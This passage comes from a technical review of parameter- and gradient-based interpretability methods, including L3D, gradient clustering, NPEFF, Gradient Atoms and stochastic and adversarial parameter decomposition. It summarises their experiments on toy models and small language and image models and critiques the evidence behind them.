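L3D needs two full-size directions for every subnetwork, one in each map, which takes a lot of memory. Chrisman and colleagues reduce this with a Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array of numbers as a small "core" array plus one factor matrix for each of its dimensions. For a weight matrix, this gives

direction ≈ U₁ G U₂ᵀ,

where G is the core and U₁ and U₂ are the factor matrices. If the weight matrix is 250 by 250 and the core is 25 by 25, the pieces contain 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500, and the direction has a rank of at most 25. The same method works for the weights of image models, which often come in arrays with four dimensions.

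Even with this saving, 100 subnetworks take 42 times as many numbers as the original matrix if each subnetwork has its own pieces in both maps. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed only one block of each real model to limit memory use and computing time.

They also had a theoretical reason to use low ranks. A circuit that handles only a few features should need a lower rank than the whole model. But they chose the ranks more or less arbitrarily.

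### Four toy models

The researchers tested L3D on four small networks that they had trained on several separate computations at once, with only a few active in any one sample, so they had a good idea of what the subnetworks should be. The table shows the settings and the average number of coefficients L3D could keep per sample, which is 0.1 times the number of subnetworks.

| Toy model | Task | Subnetworks | Coefficients per sample | Error |
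|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Reproduce 5 inputs | 5, rank 1 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition | Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10, rank 1 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Higher-rank circuits | Compute weighted sums of 30 inputs that switch on in groups of five | 8, various ranks | 0.8 | Plotted only |
| Squaring | Square each of 5 inputs | 5, rank 2 | 0.5 | 32% |

The first model compresses five features into a hidden layer with two dimensions and is trained to reproduce them. Five directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the features overlap. L3D found one subnetwork per feature, each containing the weights that encode and decode that feature. Their encoding directions were almost exactly parallel to those in the original network.

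The features overlap in this model, but the circuits don't, since each weight serves only one feature. Real networks are unlikely to keep their circuits completely separate, because then they couldn't fit many. The second model therefore has circuits that share weights. Its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, and the researchers drew the table of coefficients, A, at random between 0 and 3. The weights leading to the first output have to carry information about every input that contributes to it. Chrisman and colleagues write that this model has "5 hidden layers", but they also say it has the same architecture as the first one, so they probably mean a single hidden layer of five units.

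L3D again found one subnetwork for each input. The researchers then tried to recover A from the subnetworks. In each one, they picked the hidden unit with the largest outgoing weights and multiplied the weights along the path through it. The products closely matched the true coefficients, up to scale, with an r² of 0.92. This is the strongest result among the toy models because the researchers checked the weights inside each subnetwork as well as which input it belongs to.

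In the third model, the 30 inputs form six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are always on or off together. The researchers expected six subnetworks of rank 5. They gave L3D eight because training often got stuck in a poor solution without the spare two. Two of the eight were "dead", meaning L3D never used them during the last pass through the data, and the other six corresponded to the groups.

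L3D did nearly as well with rank-1 directions as with rank-5 directions, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that each subnetwork is a single fixed direction, so only its size and sign can vary from sample to sample. To follow five inputs that vary separately, L3D would need several subnetworks per group, and giving one subnetwork a higher rank doesn't help much. The inputs were also all positive. For five numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 80% of the squared length lies, on average, along the line where all five are equal, so a single pattern captures most of what a group does. The experiment shows that L3D can find groups of inputs that occur together, but it is a weak test of whether L3D can recover the full rank of a circuit.

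The fourth model squares each of its five inputs, which range from −1 to 1. It has four hidden layers of ten neurons and a smooth nonlinear function at each neuron, so its loss landscape is more curved than those of the other three. L3D still found one subnetwork per input, but the error rose to 32%.

### Where the errors come from

Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error in the first model to interference between features that are active in the same sample. Larger networks should have less interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. They see the drop to 6.4% in the second model as an example of this. They attribute the squaring model's errors mostly to the fixed k. With five subnetworks, keeping 10% of the coefficients means keeping half a coefficient per sample on average, and they suggest that k should have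 been at least 0.2.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because the first model also had five subnetworks and the same limit of half a coefficient per sample. The second model had a larger hidden layer, but it also had twice as many subnetworks and therefore twice as many coefficients per sample. Either change could have lowered the error.

The same problem affects another experiment on the squaring model, in which the researchers used 3, 5, 10 and 15 rank-1 subnetworks. With three, L3D covered only three of the five inputs. The error fell as the researchers added subnetworks, but the limit also rose, from 0.3 coefficients per sample to 1.5. Varying k while keeping the number of subnetworks fixed would have separated the two effects.

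The limit was the same for both models, so it can't explain why the squaring model's error was so much higher than the first model's. Curvature probably contributed. The weights that matter most for squaring 0.9 may differ from those that matter most for squaring −0.9, but a single direction has to represent both.

In each of these decompositions, even those with high error, the subnetworks L3D used corresponded to single inputs or groups of inputs. With three subnetworks for five inputs, L3D didn't blend several inputs into one direction to cover more of them. A high error can therefore mean that some circuits are missing even though the ones L3D found are accurate, so the errors matter less for the main claim than they might seem to.

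### Moving the weights along a subnetwork

Chrisman and colleagues tested whether a subnetwork affects the outputs for only some inputs. They generated 1,000 inputs, moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time and measured how much each output changed.

In the first toy model, a step along the subnetwork for feature 1 mostly affected samples in which feature 1 was active. It also slightly affected features whose encodings overlapped with that of feature 1.

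The squaring model is a better test because its landscape is curved, so a slope measured at the starting point could easily give wrong predictions. Small and moderate steps along a subnetwork changed the relevant output a lot and the others very little. Large steps began to change the others too, but the relevant output still changed far more. When the researchers moved along two subnetworks at once, the two outputs responded largely independently.

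These are good results for such a simple procedure, but the squaring model has only five computations. Each one also has its own input and output, so there is little reason for them to depend on each other. A language model's computations feed into one another, and many of them affect the same next-word prediction.

### A language model and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on two real networks, with KL divergence in place of squared error. They used little computing time and hardly tuned the settings.

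The first was an 8-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers split one attention block into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. They picked an attention block because sparse dictionary learning has struggled with attention. They identify it as block 7 in the main text, but the weights listed in the appendix belong to block 4, so it isn't clear which one they used. The image model has a similar mismatch, with block 4 in the text and block 7 in the appendix.

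The error was 40%, and they think 100 subnetworks may have been too few. To see what each subnetwork did, they used 10,000 more texts to find the tokens on which it had the most impact, averaged over 10 reference outputs. They then listed the next words whose scores were most sensitive to the subnetwork, including words whose scores would fall as well as those that would rise.

Many of the subnetworks are easy to recognize. Subnetwork 59 matters most after the word "Thank", where the likely next word is "you". Subnetwork 71 matters after phrases like "Lily and", where the model predicts another child's name. Subnetwork 21 mostly matters after "the" when the next word should be a particular place or thing, such as a hospital or a ball.

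The researchers describe the ten examples in the main text as "cherry-picked", but they list all 100 subnetworks in the appendix and say that most correspond to something a person can interpret. They leave the labelling to the reader. The full list partly supports their claim, since a large share of the subnetworks have top examples that all end in the same word or phrase. It also shows two problems.

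Several subnetworks look like duplicates. For five of them, at least four of the top five texts end in a form of "do", as in "Sara did", where the model predicts "not". Three more mostly respond to "From that", which usually continues with "day" or "moment". The subnetworks in each group may differ in ways the top examples don't show, or L3D may have split one computation into several.

Another problem is that some of the most frequently used subnetworks are hard to describe. L3D used subnetwork 48 on 36% of samples, and the subnetwork's top texts include ones ending in "brings", "They go to the" and "She ran". When a direction is active this often, a description based on its five strongest examples captures little of what it does.

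The second network was MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier, which they decomposed using 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-100. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were dead. Some of the others had an obvious theme. For one, the most sensitive label was "folding chair" on all ten of the top images, and for another it was always a killer whale or a grey whale. Other subnetworks seemed to respond to colours, backgrounds or animal faces. Overall, Chrisman and colleagues found them harder to interpret than those from the language model, despite the lower error. They suggest highlighting the pixels that matter might help, since a subnetwork could be responding to a shape that isn't obvious from the whole picture.

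All of this evidence is qualitative. Chrisman and colleagues didn't score how interpretable the subnetworks were, or compare them with directions from a simpler method such as SVD. Such a comparison would be useful because simple stories often repeat phrases like "Once upon a time" and "did not". These phrases probably produce similar gradients every time they occur, so a much cruder method might also find them.

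### How far can a local slope be trusted?

L3D treats a weight as unused on an input if changing that weight slightly has no effect. This isn't always right, because a weight can be essential and still have a gradient close to zero.

This can easily happen in attention. A head uses softmax to turn scores for the earlier tokens into attention weights that add up to 1. If there are two tokens and one scores 10 higher, it gets 99.995% of the attention. A small change to the scores then changes the attention weights about 5,500 times less than it would if the scores were equal. The weights that produce the scores will therefore have tiny gradients, even though the head would stop working without them.

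According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a related gradient-based method, such estimates work reasonably well but become unreliable in this situation. It suggests two possible remedies, averaging the slope along a path, as EAP-IG does, and learning which parts of the model are unnecessary for each input.

Lee Sharkey, a co-author of L3D, described another failure of that related method in a podcast interview, AXRP's *41* (2025). His colleagues had hand-built a small network with gates that open for some inputs and stay closed for others. The method had trouble with this seemingly easy test because of the gradients, though they eventually got it to work.

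Chrisman and colleagues give two main reasons for trusting local slopes anyway. First, related techniques such as attribution patching work in practice. Steering vectors, which researchers compute from the difference between a model's activations on two inputs and add to its activations to change its behaviour, keep working at several times their original size. Second, large models probably have more weights than they need, which may give them wide, flat regions around their trained weights, where a slope stays accurate over larger changes to the weights. The researchers acknowledge that this might not last if people start training models differently. A training method that packed subnetworks more tightly could also make them interfere with each other more, and L3D needs each input to involve only a few subnetworks.

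The evidence from attribution patching is mixed. Chrisman and colleagues cited Syed and colleagues' work as evidence that local approximations are good. Two months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), two of whom had also worked on L3D, cited the same work in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* to support the claim that gradient-based estimates are "often poor approximations" of what really matters. Both readings are fair, since EAP recovered known circuits despite its inaccurate estimates. L3D may likewise find roughly the right directions without predicting the effect of a large step along them.

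Chrisman and colleagues also hope that random references will average out the effects of curvature, but this seems unlikely to help much. The reference only changes how much each output counts, and L3D computes every gradient at the same point, W₀. More references describe the slope there more fully but give no information about the landscape further away.

The only way to find out is to take larger steps. Chrisman and colleagues did this in their toy models but reported no such tests on the language model, where they decomposed an attention block. The 100 subnetworks may therefore be missing some of the weights that determine where the block's heads attend.

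## What other unsupervised decompositions pursue the same goal?

L3D is one of several methods for finding a network's parts without first choosing a behaviour to study. These methods differ mainly in their output. Some group inputs that the model seems to handle in the same way. Others, including L3D, return directions in parameter space, and a third kind splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original model.

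### Groups of inputs

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why language models improve so smoothly as they grow. They proposed that a model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most useful ones. It may learn each skill quite suddenly, but the average over a large number of skills still follows a smooth curve. To look for these skills in a real model, they grouped tokens by their parameter gradients. They call the method quanta discovery from gradients (QDG), and it has four steps:

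1. For each token, compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token.
2. Rescale every gradient to length 1.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of gradients as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.
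4. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as points joined by links as strong as their similarity, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to find groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

The reasoning is much like L3D's. If the model uses the same part for two predictions, both gradients should be nonzero on that part's weights.

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest model in the Pythia family of open language models, which has 19 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted with a probability above about 90% into 400 clusters, many but not all of which were coherent. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, so the next token is a different number each time. In most clusters the next token is always the same, though Michaud and colleagues found on inspection that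 the model's prediction usually had a consistent basis.

QDG puts each token in exactly one cluster, so it assumes that each prediction depends on one skill. Suppose that two skills have gradients at right angles and a token uses both equally. Its gradient is at 45 degrees to each, which gives an angular similarity of 0.75 to pure examples of either skill, but QDG has to assign it to one cluster. L3D could give the token a coefficient for each skill. Michaud and colleagues call their assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that several skills contribute to each of those predictions.

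They also checked whether the clusters had the sizes their theory predicts. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope should be about −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with their theory but also with many others.

A cluster doesn't show how the model makes its predictions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, but it can replace the prompts that a person would otherwise have to write. Marks and colleagues used clusters this way in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline, which clusters tokens by their gradients to find behaviours, then searches for a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for each cluster with a method like those used for contrastive pairs.

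Clustering removes the need to think of a behaviour, but it doesn't supply matched counterfactuals. The members of a cluster share a behaviour and may differ in everything else. Without a corrupted prompt for each member, the circuit can include components that a good contrastive pair would cancel out because both prompts use them.

Marks and colleagues also clustered only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) argue that this restriction strongly favours simple linguistic behaviours. It leaves out harder cases, such as a sentence that could continue in several ways, where different parts of the model may promote different answers.

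### Clusters from sampled weights

Gordon and colleagues also cluster tokens, but they don't rely on the slope at a single point. They sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, by taking small training steps with added noise. At each setting they record the loss on a token and a quantity φ that depends on one attention head. The "susceptibility" of that head to the token is

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)],

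where w is the sampled weights, ℓ is the loss on this token and L is the average loss on all the data. A large value of either sign means that changes in the head go along with changes in how well the model predicts this token in particular. Each token gets a list of these values, one per head, and tokens with similar lists belong together.

According to Gordon and colleagues, clustering by susceptibility and clustering by gradients would be formally related if the loss landscape had no free directions. Real networks have many free directions, so the two methods can give different results.

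The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours, then searched for sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the set. They found 510 clusters. The clusters don't cover every token because the search excludes the dense middle of the data, where tokens don't form clearly separate groups.

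Many of the clusters depend on what a token does in its context. Asterisks fall into separate clusters depending on whether they mean multiplication or mark italics. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share another. Such clusters are better evidence of common processing than a cluster in which the next token is always the same. The researchers took a random sample of 30 clusters and found that, in most, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

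They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, and 259 of the 510 had a match. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller one. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the figure, partly because several features are usually active on a token, whereas each token belongs to at most one cluster.

The clusters from Pythia-14M stayed reasonably separate when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns than small ones, so the drop probably reflects the limits of the method. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and that recovering more of the structure may require dictionary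 learning.

### NPEFF: several factors for each prediction

Matena and Raffel's method, NPEFF, lets several factors contribute to one prediction. It also uses more information about each example. The gradient in QDG concerns only one possible answer, the token that came next. NPEFF uses a Fisher matrix, which takes in every answer the model might give:

F(x) = Σ p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ, summed over the possible answers y.

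For a model with n weights, this is an n-by-n matrix. It predicts how far a small change δ in the weights will move the model's predictions on x:

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ.

Suppose a model has two weights and doesn't use the second on some input. Its Fisher matrix for that input might have a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 then gives a divergence of about ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, and changing the second gives none.

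NPEFF looks for shared directions hⱼ, and an amount Wᵢⱼ of each one for every example, that minimize

Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ‖², with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization approximates each example's Fisher matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each built from a single direction. Their coefficients can't be negative, so the matrices can't cancel each other out. L3D allows coefficients of either sign but limits how many it keeps. Its randomly sampled reference outputs serve part of the same purpose as the Fisher matrix, because they bring in outputs other than the correct one.

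For a model with 360 million weights, a Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so Matena and Raffel never build it. They use random projections to compress each gradient to around 8,000 or 16,000 numbers, then factorize the compressed gradients. They recover directions in the weights with a technique that relies on each direction involving relatively few weights.

A revised version of the paper reports results on four tasks for SmolLM2, a language model of the size just mentioned. On one task, sorting questions by topic, human raters saw a common theme in 78% of the components, compared with 3% of random groups of questions. The top questions for one component were all about how to lose weight quickly.

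Matena and Raffel then moved the weights along each direction. They measured how much the predictions changed on the examples where the component was strongest, relative to random examples. A ratio of 10 means the change was ten times as large on the component's strongest examples.

| Method | Sentiment | Question topics | User requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
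| NPEFF, using one gradient per example | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of the gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

SVD did much worse than NPEFF on all four tasks. Clustering came closer to NPEFF, except on sentiment. SVD's poor results make it less likely that it would have matched L3D on simple stories, though nobody has tested that directly.

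The version of NPEFF that uses only one gradient per example, for the model's most likely answer, was slightly more selective than the full method, but its components were less varied. On question topics, 95% of its components had top examples that all received the same prediction, compared with 36% for the full method and almost 100% for gradient clustering. A decomposition that uses the gradient of a single answer therefore tends to sort inputs by that answer, which may be why the examples within most QDG clusters shared the same next token.

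The user still has to choose the number of components, and this choice affects what NPEFF finds. When Matena and Raffel used more components, general ones tended to split into several specific ones.

### Gradient Atoms: decomposing what a model learns from documents

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, decomposes the gradients of whole documents to find directions that many documents have in common. Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data usually start with a behaviour and score every document's influence on it, but Rosser does not choose a behaviour first. *ELROND* (2026) applies a similar approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

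Rosser used Gemma-3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. This left 2.2 million trainable weights in 136 matrices. The decomposition works as follows:

1. **Gradients.** For each document, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the trainable weights.
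2. **Curvature correction.** Changing the weights affects the loss much more in some directions than in others, and the sensitive directions would otherwise dominate. An approximation called EKFAC gives a set of directions for each matrix and a number λ for the sensitivity of each direction. Keep the gradient's coordinates along the 50 most sensitive directions per matrix, and divide each coordinate by √λ (with a tiny constant added to λ to avoid dividing by zero). If λ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, coordinates of 10 and 1 both become 1. Each document now has 136 × 50 = 6,800 numbers.
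3. **Dictionary learning.** Rescale each document's list to length 1 and approximate it as ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ dⱼ, where the dⱼ are 500 shared directions, called atoms. A penalty on the coefficients cᵢⱼ makes most of them zero.
4. **Coherence score.** For each atom, take the 20 documents that use it most and average the cosine similarity of their original gradients over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the gradients all point the same way.
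5. **Conversion to a weight change.** Reverse the projection to turn each atom into a full-length direction v, and change the weights from W to W + sv or W − sv, where s is the size of the step.

The penalty in step 3 needs tuning. At 0.1, an atom typically applied to about 100 documents. At 0.01, it applied to about 2,500, half of the dataset, and so mixed unrelated patterns. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero.

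Five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, correcting grammar, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. The coherent atoms grouped documents by type of task, such as arithmetic or editing, rather than by subject, such as science or history. As with L3D, there was some duplication, with three of the top 50 atoms about correcting grammar and five about writing code.

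Rosser tested whether the atoms control behaviour by picking five of them and trying five step sizes in each direction. A simple text search checked the responses to 100 questions per behaviour, for example for lines that start with a bullet. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
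| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The effect on bulleted lists is impressive, since nobody specified lists as a target. Code only fell from 42% to 28%, although Rosser writes that all five atoms suppress their behaviour to near zero. The gains of 1 and 5 points could easily be chance, because a rate near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and these are the best of ten attempts.

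A behaviour's rate can fall to 0% even if the atom doesn't cleanly control that one behaviour. For example, the model stopped asking for missing input but replied "Okay." to incomplete requests. With large steps along the yes/no atom, it lost coherence, which would also lower the count of yes/no answers. Comparing each atom with a random change of the same size would help separate specific effects from general damage.

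The coherence score poorly predicted how well an atom worked. The bulleted-list atom scored barely above 0.1 but had by far the largest effect, while the most coherent of the five raised yes/no answers by only 12 points. Some of the 457 atoms below 0.1 may therefore be useful too, but Rosser didn't steer with any of them.

Even a successful atom isn't necessarily a circuit. Its gradients come from the loss on fine-tuning documents, so it represents a change that would make the model better or worse at a group of documents. The model may not currently use that direction. In the one-weight network from the first section, for example, the weight's gradient would still be 3 if the weight were zero and contributed nothing to the output. L3D has the same weakness, because its directions also come from parameter gradients. Gradient Atoms is also limited because its gradients cover only the matrices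 that LoRA added, while most of the computation happens in the frozen weights.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A third group of methods decomposes the network's weights rather than the effects of changing them. The goal is to find parts that add up to the original weights, with the model needing only a few of them on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD uses gradients only to estimate which pieces of the network's parameters matter on each input. It then runs the model with only the top k pieces and adjusts the pieces so that the output matches the full model's. It also favours simple pieces, since otherwise the whole model could count as one piece.

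APD worked on toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues list three problems with it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each piece takes as much memory as the whole model. The method finds the right answer only within a narrow range of settings, and in particular needs a good value of k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. It also depends on gradient estimates of importance, which can be wrong.

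Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A small network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

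where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between fully on and fully off. SPD trains the pieces and the predictions so that the model's output hardly changes, whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The random numbers matter because removing all the unimportant pieces together is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only checked this would treat both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so SPD has to treat both as important.

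The test also discourages SPD from producing pieces that the model doesn't have. If a decomposition had a separate copy of the same operation for every input, with only one copy marked as important each time, the random numbers would turn many of the other copies partly on, and the output would be far too large.

Backups are still a problem for SPD. In the earlier example of max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the output stays at 1 as long as a is on, whether b is on, off or in between. If each head were one piece, SPD could mark a as important and b as unimportant, and the penalty would favour this. The backup would still exist as a piece of the weights, but nothing would show that it can take over on this input.

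L3D only has to reconstruct gradients, while SPD checks whether the output stays about the same when pieces of the weights are partly or completely removed. This should help with the attention weights that L3D can miss, because removing a large piece of an essential weight changes the output even if the weight's gradient is close to zero.

### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended it to transformers, starting with a two-layer model that had learned to copy the token after a marker. SPD recovered the expected circuit of two attention steps. It needed one piece in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens.

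The paper's second experiment used GPT-2 Small and only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport in that athlete's sentence and had little effect on the other sentence. With so few sentences, most pieces aren't needed, and training can use them to build a new computation. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes replaced only some of the layers with their decomposed versions, so that the pieces couldn't depend on one another.

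In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, apart from its embeddings, for the first time. It was the small four-layer, 67-million-parameter model mentioned in the first section. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds to SPD's random test a search for the combination of partial removals that damages the output most, and trains the pieces to withstand it. It also penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs, to break up any that combine several mechanisms.

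VPD used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces. On average, 205 were important at each token position. The number used changed little when between half and four times as many pieces were available. This is an advantage over NPEFF, whose components split when the user asks for more.

The decomposition isn't exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.84 with random removals and 2.94 when only the important pieces are on. Bushnaq and colleagues compared these losses with the original model's losses during training. With random removals, the decomposed model performs as well as the original did after 27% of its training, and with only the important pieces, as well as it did after 12%. A good deal of what the model learned is missing, though less than these percentages may make it seem, because a language model improves quickly at first and slowly later.

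Removing some combinations of the unimportant pieces also still changes the output substantially. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

VPD shows what a decomposition of attention can look like. In one layer, a piece of the query matrix is active on words like "is", and a piece of the key matrix is active on "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues then connected pieces into circuits for particular behaviours, including closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". A person specifies the behaviour at that stage, but the decomposition has already produced the parts of the circuit.

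It isn't clear that VPD will work on much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, compared it with a new method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one matrix from each of three models. In the main test, a language model was given four texts on which one piece of the matrix was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and ASPD scored 0.62. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

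The paper attributes VPD's weaker results to learning mostly from the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix being decomposed. ASPD learns from the output of the matrix itself. It also ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations, and the piece is on only when the feature is. Adding the matrix's output as a training target for VPD improved its results, which supports the explanation, though they stayed below ASPD's. However, ASPD's developers ran these comparisons, and VPD may have scored no better than guessing partly because it needed different settings.

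ASPD also drops some of the requirements that made VPD's pieces plausible as mechanisms. It doesn't train its pieces to add up to the original weights or to survive arbitrary removals, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects in the researchers' tests. The pieces only have to reproduce what the matrix does to typical activations. This makes ASPD closer to sparse dictionary learning than SPD and VPD are, and makes it easier for pieces to give the right result in a different way from the model.

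In the circuit that picks Mary over John, ASPD found pieces that match the induction, duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, and showed how some of them pass information to others. It used no labels from that circuit, but the researchers already knew which roles to look for, which made the pieces much easier to recognize than they would be in a circuit nobody had studied.

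## What changes when curated pairs are fed to a gradient decomposition?

Chrisman and colleagues suggest two ways to aim L3D at a chosen behaviour. Both change the reference output, which normally comes from another random sample. A researcher could instead choose a sample that differs from the first only in the behaviour of interest, or keep the sample the same and take the reference output from a different model.

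They tested neither idea. Nobody else seems to have published a direct test of curated pairs, perhaps because most later work on decomposing weights uses other methods. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, for example, describes L3D but builds on stochastic parameter decomposition.

L3D's formula still lets us predict much of what would happen. The algebra below goes beyond Chrisman and colleagues' paper, and no experiment has confirmed it.

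### What the second input contributes

Let the divergence be half the squared error, which gets rid of a factor of 2. If x is the sample and x′ is its partner, L3D's gradient is

g = J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x′)).

This is the earlier formula for squared error, written more compactly. J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each weight when the input is x, and J(x)ᵀ is its transpose.

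The partner appears only inside f(x′), so L3D uses the model's output on x′ but nothing about how the model computed it. If the two outputs are equal, the gradient is zero, however differently the model processed the two inputs. Two partners with the same output give the same gradient, even if one matches the sample almost word for word and the other is about something else. Weights that the model uses in the same way on both inputs don't cancel, because the formula subtracts nothing from J(x).

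KL divergence leads to the same conclusions. If it measures how far the model's output is from the reference, the formula keeps its form, with probabilities in the brackets and a Jacobian for the logits. Suppose the model gives Mary 90% and John 10% in the usual sentence, but 50% each when "Alex" replaces the second "John". The differences are 0.4 and −0.4, so

g = 0.4 × ∇_W (logit of Mary − logit of John), measured on the original sentence.

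This is the parameter gradient of the logit difference, multiplied by a constant. The Alex sentence has only helped to choose the metric. A researcher could get the same direction by writing down the logit difference and never building the second sentence. (In a real model, the probabilities of other words would shift a little too, which would add some smaller terms.)

Curated pairs would still be better than random ones for someone interested in a single behaviour. But they would help less than they do in patching, where they also remove the computation that both inputs share.

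### Making the shared part cancel

The missing subtraction comes from using each pair in both directions. With x′ as the sample and x as its partner, the gradient is J(x′)ᵀ (f(x′) − f(x)). Adding this to the original gradient gives

(J(x) − J(x′))ᵀ (f(x) − f(x′)).

Weights that affect both outputs in the same way now have zero gradient. This sum is the gradient of half the squared distance between the two outputs if both vary with the weights. L3D instead holds the reference output fixed.

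A model with two weights shows the difference. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The inputs x = (1, 1) and x′ = (1, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 2 and 1.

| | w₁ (shared) | w₂ (specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for x, with x′ as the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for x′, with x as the reference | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, applied to w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ | 0 | −1 |

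L3D's usual gradient treats the two weights alike, but the sum isolates w₂. Attribution patching doesn't need this correction because it multiplies the gradient by the change in each activation, and w₁x₁ is the same on both inputs.

The researcher has to add the two gradients together before L3D decomposes them. If the gradients are separate samples, L3D can learn one direction along (1, 1) and another along (1, 0), neither of which isolates w₂, and reconstruct each gradient with a single coefficient.

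On ordinary data, L3D might separate the shared weight without this correction. Some samples would use w₁ without w₂, so giving w₁ its own direction would reduce the reconstruction error. Curation removes that variety. If every pair consists of (1, 1) and (1, 0), every one-way gradient is (1, 1), and a single diagonal direction would reconstruct them all with zero error, even though it mixes the behaviour with shared machinery. Holding everything else constant makes a pair good for patching, but using many such pairs could make L3D's results worse. Mixing in ordinary samples, or varying the shared part from one pair to the next, should help.

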